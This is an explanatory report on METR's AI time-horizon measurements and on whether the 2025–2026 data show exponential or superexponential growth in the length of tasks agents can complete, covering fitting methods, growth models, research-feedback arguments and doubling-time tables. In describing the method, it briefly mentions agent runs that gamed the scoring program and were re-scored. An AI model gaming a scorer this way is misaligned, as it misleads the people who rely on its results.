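# Whether 2025–2026 Time-Horizon Data Show Superexponential Growth in the Length of Tasks AI Agents Can Complete

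## Time horizons and the three growth curves in dispute

An AI agent's time horizon measures its ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is estimated, from a fitted curve, to have a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since estimated it for dozens of models. Time horizons plotted against release dates rise so regularly that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

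Forecasters disagree about the shape of that rise. The doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the best measured time horizon doubles, may have stayed roughly constant since 2019. It may have shortened once, around 2023 or 2024, and held steady afterwards. Or it may keep shrinking with each doubling. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed this third pattern. The three possibilities are hard to tell apart over a year but diverge by orders of magnitude over a few years.

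### From timed people to a time horizon

To compute time horizons, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do timed, self-contained tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of a thirtyfold improvement, takes eight hours.

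Each task then receives a single figure, its human time, which is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained the choice in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Some people take many times longer than others over the same task, and an ordinary average would let the slowest dominate. METR leaves failed attempts out because people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty: they get bored, or they have never used the one tool that matters. Where METR has no usable timing, an expert's estimate stands in. That is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the enlarged set on which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January. (The original set goes by TH1.0. A third, TH2, came with the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant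 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.)

An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The agent attempts each task several times, eight in the original work and six in METR's later practice, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program and re-score any they find.

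The last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. With t for a task's human time, the agent's probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses two numbers for each agent, h and β, that make its record of passes and failures as likely as possible. To stop a family of near-identical tasks from swamping the rest, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the family's size. The slope β governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

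t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Under this curve, an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.8 has an 84% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 64% for a one-hour task and 25% for an eight-hour task, and its 80% time horizon is about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real agents, whose 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones, which corresponds to β between roughly 0.8 and 1. The two horizons doubled at nearly the same rate.

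The 80% time horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% time horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so a change at one end moves the other. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that an agent can get better at hard tasks and see its 80% time horizon fall. Getting better at easy tasks can also lower the 50% time horizon. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been keeping the curve shallow.

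### What a time horizon does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, and the time an agent spends is not part of the calculation. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

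An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, so the fair comparison is a new hire or a freelance contractor. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer measures of success. METR adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs human help half as often may need it for longer each time, because its failures will tend to be more complicated.

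A 50% time horizon describes success across a population of tasks, and a model may be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at any particular one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded on every run for around a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its model of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous one.

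### The three curves

This procedure does not push the results towards an exponential because, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, it doesn't use release dates to fit the success curves. METR uses the dates only afterwards, when it plots the time horizons of frontier models (those with the longest time horizon measured at their release) against them. METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The accompanying paper noted that growth might have become faster from 2024.

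Write h(t) for the best time horizon t months after some starting date, and h₀ for its value on that date. A steady exponential has one constant doubling time d:

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d

On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line that climbs one unit, meaning one doubling, every d months.

The faster exponential is a straight line with one bend in it. Up to a break at month b the doubling time is d₁, and after it a shorter d₂:

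log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + b/d₁ + (t − b)/d₂, for t later than b

Superexponential growth has no final straight stretch, since its doubling times go on shrinking. The usual way to write it down lets each doubling take a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first takes d months, the second takes dr, the third dr², and so on. The total time for n doublings is

S = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

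Multiply both sides by r and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the first term and the last, leaving S(1 − r) = d(1 − r^n), and therefore

S = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and S approaches d/(1 − r). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into d/(1 − r) months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. An AI agent with an infinite horizon would have at least a 50% chance of completing a task of any length. Kwa and colleagues allow that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have such a horizon.

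Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, and the reason shows when the formula is turned around. Setting T = d/(1 − r), the time horizon at month t is

h(t) = h₀ / (1 − t/T)^k, where k = log 2 / log(1/r)

and the denominator reaches zero at t = T. Superexponential growth need not do this. If successive doublings took d, d/2, d/3 and d/4 months, every one would be shorter than the last, but those fractions add up without limit, so the time horizon would stay finite on every date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore a weaker claim than a date at which the horizon runs off the chart, and evidence for the former is not automatically evidence for the latter.

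Forecasts depend heavily on the value of r. At r = 1 the third curve is the steady exponential, and above 1 growth slows down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses the same parameter in its timelines model and calls it the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR notes that changing it can move that model's date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

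### Twenty months from a one-hour start

If the best time horizon today is one hour, a constant seven-month doubling time would raise it to about 7 hours in 20 months, after 20/7, or 2.86, doublings. A constant four-month doubling time would raise it to 32 hours in the same period, after five doublings.

If the first doubling again takes four months but r = 0.9, the number of doublings n in 20 months satisfies 4(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 = 20. This gives 0.9^n = 0.5, so n = 6.58 and the time horizon reaches about 96 hours. With r = 0.85, the same calculation gives 0.85^n = 0.25, so n = 8.53 and the time horizon reaches about 370 hours.

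| Growth of the time horizon | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 20 months | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 7-month doubling | 2.2 hours | 3.3 hours | 7.2 hours | never |
| Constant 4-month doubling | 4 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | never |
| First doubling 4 months, r = 0.9 | 4.3 hours | 10.4 hours | 96 hours | after 40 months |
| First doubling 4 months, r = 0.85 | 4.6 hours | 12.8 hours | 370 hours | after about 27 months |

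The values in the last data column range from roughly one day to more than two months of working time. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.85 multiplies the 20-month result by nearly four.

The argument has lasted because two of the curves stay close together in the earlier columns. After a year, a constant four-month doubling time gives 8 hours and r = 0.9 gives 10.4 hours, a gap of 30%. METR's error bars on a single model have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction. A year of measurements could therefore show quite clearly that growth was faster than a seven-month doubling, but not whether the doubling time was shrinking.

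### Why a shorter average doubling time is not enough

An average doubling time is the length of a period divided by the number of doublings in it, so it depends only on where the period starts and ends. The r = 0.9 curve above doubles 6.58 times in 20 months, an average of 3.04 months per doubling. A steady exponential with a doubling time of 3.04 months would also start at one hour and finish at 96, but at month 10 it would be at 9.8 hours, while the accelerating curve would be at 6.6. Detecting acceleration therefore requires at least one measurement in the middle of the period, precise enough to show that the horizon is below the steady exponential.

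A fall in the average doubling time from one period to the next does not establish superexponential growth either, because a single switch to a faster exponential rate would also produce it. The online post *METR Time Horizons* compares growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024, or doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. It describes the faster pace as temporary, with slower growth expected to return in 2026 or 2027.

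The average doubling time can keep falling for years after acceleration has stopped. If doublings take seven months for the first 28 months and four months from then on, the average since the beginning is 5.3 months at 20 months after the switch, 4.9 at 40 months and 4.6 at 60. It is more useful to compare doublings on the same side of the break. If growth has switched to a faster exponential, the fifth doubling after the break takes four months, the same as the first. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), the fifth takes 2.6 months.

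METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on which years are included. By Rein's account, the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and gave a doubling time of four months. Extending the series back to 2019 gave seven months, so both rates were present in the data from the start. In September 2025, Rein's best guess, offered with very low confidence, was a four-month trend that was "still just exponential". Rein also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate straight lines to 10 or 15 points.

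Some errors in METR's estimates of human task times don't change the shape of the growth curve. If every task takes humans half as long as METR thinks, every time horizon is twice as high as it should be, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart is one doubling too high, with its slope and curvature unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the full calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

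An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend and can make a straight trend look curved. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, and credits Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, with pointing out that consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If those estimates are too high, time horizons will seem to grow faster as agents move from tasks that people have timed to tasks whose length was only estimated.

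## Theoretical reasons to expect doublings to speed up or not

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans could make a straight trend look curved, but there are also arguments that the true trend should curve. Forecasters who make these arguments often conflate two mechanisms. With intrinsic acceleration, each doubling of the time horizon requires less improvement in AI than the previous one, so doublings take less time even if AI improves at its usual pace. With research feedback, each doubling requires as much improvement as before, but AI improves faster because AI systems do part of the research.

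A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, helps to keep the two apart. The time horizon in it depends on effective compute, which is the computation spent on training multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it. This gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

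where growth means the yearly change in a logarithm, and γ is the number of horizon doublings that come with one doubling of effective compute. If γ and the growth rates in the bracket are constant, the result is a steady exponential. Intrinsic acceleration means that γ rises as horizons get longer. Research feedback leaves γ alone and raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

The two mechanisms should affect other measures of ability differently. Research feedback speeds up AI progress generally, so other measures should rise faster too. Intrinsic acceleration comes from the relation between ability and task length, so the time horizon could curve upwards while other measures keep their old pace. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This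 suggests that the 2024 speed-up came from faster AI progress generally rather than from intrinsic acceleration.

### Fewer new skills per doubling

The most intuitive argument for intrinsic acceleration is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. An agent that can do one-day tasks but not two-day tasks presumably lacks skills that matter only for the longer ones, such as keeping useful notes or noticing that an early decision was wrong. A two-year project, however, requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't. If AI systems gain skills at a constant rate, later doublings should therefore take less time. For example, if each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the one before, it takes 10% less time, which gives the r = 0.9 curve.

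The later skills may also be harder to learn. If each doubling requires 10% fewer skills but each skill takes 11% longer to acquire, the two effects cancel. Nobody has counted the skills or measured how hard they are to learn. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, rejects the AI Futures Project's version of the argument, in which "meta-skills" let people carry out projects of any length. A reply from the project's side accepted that the data at the time hardly distinguished the exponential and superexponential curves. It said the case was conceptual, because it seemed very unintuitive that late doublings should require as much effective compute as early ones.

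Employers hire people for years after a week's trial because people who do well for a week tend to do well for months. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, an online essay, points out that AI systems can already pass many such trials but still can't do most of the jobs. Success on short tasks predicts success on long ones much less well for AI than for people, so an intuition drawn from human careers may not apply to AI. The essay still calls it plausible that an AI able to do weeks of real work could soon do years of it. But benchmark tasks resemble work trials more than real work, so by the time an agent can do a week of real work, its measured time horizon may be several months. On this view, growth looks exponential while time horizons are hours or days and becomes superexponential only later.

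Whitfill and colleagues come closer to measuring γ. They took two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. With algorithms held fixed, a constant γ means that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. One common slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, and for 95% after they corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute and, if anything, levelled off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and these models' horizons were far shorter than the longest ones now in dispute. Over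 the range tested, though, there is no sign that each doubling of the time horizon took a smaller multiple of compute than the last.

### Matching people at every length

Another argument for faster doublings is that an artificial general intelligence able to complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential, with the time horizon becoming infinite on the date the system is deployed. METR calls this a good argument in its January note on limitations.

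If general intelligence requires the trend to bend upward, then either the trend will bend or current methods will never reach general intelligence. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* says the argument somewhat begs the question for this reason, and leans towards the view that current methods will never get there. The argument also doesn't establish when the trend would bend, since growth could stay exponential for a decade and go vertical in the last month.

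The horizon may not have to be infinite, either. A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, which is 13.3 doublings from an eight-hour horizon. Those doublings would take about four and a half years at four months each and under eight years at seven months each, so a steady exponential would soon pass the longest task any one person could finish. An AI with a thousand-year horizon might strike everyone as superintelligent, and horizons could reach that length without the doublings speeding up.

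It is also unclear whether people can reliably complete tasks of any length, which *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* questions. The answer depends partly on whether the horizon is defined relative to human reliability.

### Errors per step

A more mechanical argument treats a long task as a chain of steps. Hilton attributes this model to Toby Ord: every step is equally hard, and the agent has to get through all of them. If it fails at each step with probability e, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. The 50% time horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which this equals one half:

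n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e when e is small. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 0.1% gives about 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate only if e halves at regular intervals. With a four-month doubling time, e takes four months to fall from 1% to 0.5% and also four months to fall from 0.01% to 0.005%.

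Only unrepaired errors ruin a task, and these could fall faster than that if agents also learn to repair their errors. For example, an agent's raw error rate might halve every six months, while the share of errors it repairs starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points over the same interval.

| Month | Errors per step | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | 50% time horizon | Doubling time over the last six months |
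|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 139 steps | – |
| 6 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.2% | 347 steps | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 0.25% | 70% | 0.075% | 924 steps | 4.2 months |
| 18 | 0.125% | 80% | 0.025% | 2,773 steps | 3.8 months |
| 24 | 0.0625% | 90% | 0.00625% | 11,090 steps | 3.0 months |

This growth is superexponential even though neither kind of improvement is speeding up, because each equal rise in the share of errors repaired removes a larger fraction of those that remain. Going from 50% to 60% repaired removes a fifth of the remaining errors, while going from 80% to 90% removes half. The horizon would be infinite if the share reached 100%, but if the share stopped rising at 90%, the doubling time would immediately return to six months.

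*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that an agent's time horizon must stay finite, because no known method reduces an error rate to exactly zero. Given enough steps, an agent with any chance of an unrecoverable mistake will eventually make one. The essay distinguishes these random slips from difficulty. A video game with fifty levels takes longer to program than one with two, but it isn't much harder, and an agent that fails at it has probably slipped along the way. Other tasks take people a long time because the right approach is hard to see. According to the essay, growth should stay exponential if slips limit agents. If difficulty limits them, growth should become superexponential once agents are capable enough to see the solutions, and remain so until slips become the limit again.

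METR's data give some evidence that random slips are not the only cause of agents' failures. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 got the same result on every run. With six runs per task, an agent limited only by slips would be that consistent on at most about 7% of them. A constant error rate would also make the 80% time horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% one, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter.

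Hilton's alternative model fits that gap better. The longer a task is, the more likely it is to contain one especially hard subtask, and the difficulty of that subtask can stand in for the difficulty of the whole. In the version worked out in the discussion of Hilton's post, the task gets t random draws from some distribution and the agent gets h draws from the same one. The agent succeeds if it has the highest draw. Any of the t + h draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of success is

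h / (t + h) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's success curve with a slope β of 1, which makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 seems to have failed mostly because some tasks were too hard for it. This removes one obstacle to superexponential growth but does not show that such growth will happen. In Hilton's model, the logarithm of h behaves like an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. If that rating rises by the same number of points every year, h grows exponentially.

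Repairing mistakes should matter most where work is easy to check. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research's spring 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes agents that write a set of tests for a program and then keep working until the program passes. Bad decisions do little lasting damage because the tests expose them. For tasks of this kind that need few new ideas, the post estimates a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years, about 20 times what METR's tasks would suggest. It concludes that the time horizon on these tasks is already well into superexponential growth.

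That conclusion rests on a small number of very large projects. In two of them, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. This is good evidence of a long horizon, but a single jump on one kind of task could also have produced that horizon, and the post has no series of measurements showing that doubling times are shrinking. It also puts the 90% time horizon on these tasks far below the 50% one.

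### AI that speeds up AI research

Research feedback could speed up doublings even if long tasks have no special property. AI research requires computing power and researchers' time, and an AI that can do research engineers' work adds to the supply of researchers. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation was likely once the best time horizon reached tens of hours. *METR Time Horizons* gives a higher threshold, with a guess that horizons of about six months would let AI companies roughly double the pace of their research and development.

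A faster pace of research doesn't by itself make growth superexponential. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and left compute alone, time horizons would grow 1.46 times as fast. A four-month doubling time would fall to 2.7 months and stay there, so growth would be faster but still exponential. Doubling times would keep shrinking only if AI's contribution kept growing.

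Whether it does depends on a race against diminishing returns. Growth economists describe it with an equation that both Tadepalli and Whitfill and colleagues adapt:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ is positive, because the easy ideas come first and each further improvement takes more effort. With feedback, R depends on A. If a 1% rise in A raises research output by η%, the numerator grows as A^(λη) and the denominator as A^φ. Progress speeds up only if λη is greater than φ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states the same condition as a ratio, the returns to software research, which must exceed one. It adds that the ratio should fall as software nears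 its maximum efficiency.

Tadepalli breaks the feedback into two parts and finds that both have to be strong. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow down the rest. It must also get more work out of each chip, or a fixed stock of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons since 2023 and the spread of human completion times in METR's task set to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above one. The return for work per chip is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

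Both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of runaway progress, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published estimates.

Even if the central estimate is right, the acceleration would be gentle at first. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), where r is the return. With a return of 1.07, progress gets about 5% faster per doubling, which would be very hard to see on a chart of time horizons, while with a return of 0.7 it gets 19% slower. The calculation isn't evidence that time horizons are already growing superexponentially, because it assumes a constant doubling time of 131 days.

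Scarce compute for experiments could cancel the feedback. Tadepalli counts the compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute their experiments would use. In the AXRP interview, Rein said that progress might remain bottlenecked by compute and data even with several orders of magnitude more research talent. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only input that matters, in which case extra AI researchers add nothing. Estimates of how easily research labour can replace research compute range from not at all to quite easily.

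Redwood Research takes an intermediate view, expecting agents that excel at software that is easy to check to speed up machine-learning research at AI companies moderately before something else limits progress, since most of that research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. The AI Futures Project has also lowered its expectations of how much AI will help before coding is fully automated. Largely for that reason, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did.

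### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

The speed-up since 2024 may have come from the growing amount of compute that AI companies put into reinforcement learning, and that growth may soon slow. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, it can grow a hundredfold without the company buying more chips, but once it uses half, it can at most double. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year.

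*METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on this limit. After the slowdown, time horizons would still be about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, because two years of 3.5-month doublings contain 3.4 more doublings than two years of seven-month ones. On a logarithmic chart, this growth would appear as a steep stretch between two shallower ones. None of the three curves fits the whole period, and anyone who looked only at the years around the first bend could mistake the growth for superexponential.

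The timing is the weak point because it rests on a guess that reinforcement learning compute could grow faster than total compute for about another year. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues considered the same possibility, that companies were taking the easiest gains first, but still thought this kind of training was more likely than not to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level. Redwood Research also believed that easy gains had made progress unusually fast in 2025, and expected it to slow in 2026. It reversed that forecast early in 2026, partly because new models had beaten its expectations and partly because it expected a large increase in training compute, mostly for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The end of a one-off gain from one kind of training doesn't slow the overall trend if gains from another kind replace it.

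The same reasoning applies to inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each task. If inference scaling has driven the recent gains, as Ord believes, growth should slow when the extra computation becomes too expensive. That limit did not look close in September 2025. Rein said that METR let agents use about 8 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and that on longer tasks this still cost at least ten times less than hiring a person. However, Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive.

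### Practice on long tasks

Reinforcement learning also takes more time and compute as tasks get longer. A one-month task takes a person about 167 working hours. An agent that works five times as fast needs 33 hours for one attempt, and if the attempt is scored only at the end, it provides no training signal until then. Each doubling of task length doubles the time and compute needed for an attempt.

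If training needs a fixed number of full-length attempts and gets a fixed share of all compute, task length can grow only as fast as compute does. Compute that grows three- to fourfold a year doubles every six to eight months. Training that relied entirely on full-length attempts would therefore produce steady exponential growth in task length, at close to the pace seen before 2024.

Agents escape this limit to the extent that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Redwood Research thinks some of this transfer may not be hard, but it sees judgement as an exception. In its experience, agents often make poor choices in cases that aren't straightforward, and their judgement improves much more slowly than their general ability to act and transfers poorly between fields. If long projects mostly add skills of this kind, the argument from skills could fail, because each doubling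 may require fewer new skills but each skill may take longer to learn. Growth could then be superexponential for software that tests can check, and exponential or slower for work that needs a person to judge its quality.

### Slower growth in compute

Growth in compute has helped drive the trend throughout, but that growth may not last. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training compute had increased at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 (2019), and were unsure whether there was capacity for many more such increases within five years. *METR Time Horizons* expects compute growth to reach its limit after 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. Redwood Research expects growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investors' willingness to invest runs short.

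Whitfill and colleagues work out what that would do to time horizons. They start from the equation for the growth rate of algorithms, with compute for experiments as the only research input. For that growth rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/φ times the rate of experimental compute. They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. The growth of the time horizon becomes

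γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. In this model, slower compute growth slows time horizons both directly and by allowing fewer experiments, which slows progress in algorithms.

The paper estimates OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and uses the company's spending projections to extend the estimate to 2030. Under these projections, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% time horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies, because more of the growth needed to reach it would happen during the slowdown.

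The model assumes that the time horizon grew at one constant rate from 2019 to 2025, in step with compute. If the growth rate roughly doubled in 2024 while compute kept growing at its old rate, as *METR Time Horizons* maintains, then something other than compute can affect the trend, and the delays could be shorter. The model also excludes research feedback by assumption, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show that a compute slowdown would outweigh that feedback.

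Slower growth in compute could also hide intrinsic acceleration. If γ rose by 10% while effective compute grew 9% more slowly, the two changes would cancel and the chart would show a straight line. Under OpenAI's projections, compute growth would not slow enough to cause this before about 2028, so measurements from 2025 and 2026 should test intrinsic acceleration more cleanly than those from the end of the decade.

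## The 2025–2026 measurements and their error bars

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's first chart with a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. By the November 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The longest time horizon METR had measured therefore rose from around 50 minutes to about 40 hours between February 2025 and November 2026. That is 5.6 doublings within 21 months, an average of less than four months each.

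That is much faster than the doubling every seven months that METR reported for 2019 to early 2025. The readings within those 21 months indicate whether the doubling time was still shrinking.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's estimates for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. For those three models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table below shows METR's usual margin of error, about a factor of two in each direction. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR gets its 95% intervals by redrawing its data at random many times and refitting the success curve each time.

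| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | about half to double | TH1.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | about half to double | TH1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | about half to double | TH1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | about half to double | TH1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | TH1.0 |
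| Claude Opus 4.5, re-estimated | November 2025 | about 5 hours | up to about 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – | TH2 |

The time horizons of neighbouring models often differ by less than their error bars. Grok 4's horizon was 20% longer than o3's, and GPT-5's was 25% longer than Grok 4's, but each horizon estimate could be off by a factor of two. Comparisons between models are more reliable than these error bars suggest, because the models attempted the same tasks. If METR picked tasks that are easy for agents, it would overestimate all the horizons together, and the growth rate would hardly change.

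METR also warns against treating its list as complete, since it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If METR skips a record-setting model, the chart shows a pause followed by a jump, even if progress was smooth.

### Doubling times by period

Later publications report shorter doubling times, from about 210 days down to about 110. These estimates cover overlapping periods and include many of the same models, so they are not independent evidence of a steady speed-up.

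| Period | Measurements used | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, "historical" rate | TH1.0 | about 210 days | – |
| 2024 | TH1.0 | about 185 days | – |
| January to August 2025 | TH1.0, up to GPT-5 | about 135 days | – |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for models from before 2023 | 196 days | – |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1, up to Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
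| Up to November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 2.1 to 4.9 months |

The first three rows come from the count in ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted two weeks after GPT-5 came out. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Some people had argued that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring even faster progress, with an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

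The next two rows come from METR's January 2026 release of TH1.1. METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the 196-day doubling time for 2019 to 2025 still relies on TH1.0 for its early years. Because that figure also includes the faster recent years, doubling before 2023 must have taken longer than 196 days, and the difference between 196 and 131 days understates how much the pace changed.

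The last row is from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. A trend based only on TH1.1 and TH2 can't start before 2023 unless METR has since run older models on the newer tasks.

The 135-day, 196-day and 131-day figures all include GPT-5's result. The 135-day and 131-day figures depend largely on the same 2025 models, so their closeness is weak confirmation. The new evidence in the November figure comes from METR's measurements after January 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, a few other models on TH1.1, and the results on TH2.

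Doubling times estimated over short periods are also unstable, because an error in the number of doublings matters more when there are few. At a doubling time of 135 days, there were only about 1.7 doublings between January and ryan_greenblatt's post in August 2025. An error of half a doubling, which is a 40% error in one model's time horizon, would move the estimate to between 105 and 190 days, a range that includes the 185-day pace of 2024. The three years from 2023 to 2025 had 8.4 doublings, so the same error would move the estimate only to between 124 and 139 days.

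For 2024, ryan_greenblatt's count gives a doubling time of 185 days, but METR's early fit to that year's models alone gave about four months. A long period gives a stable average but hides any change within it, and the error bars over a short period are too large to show one.

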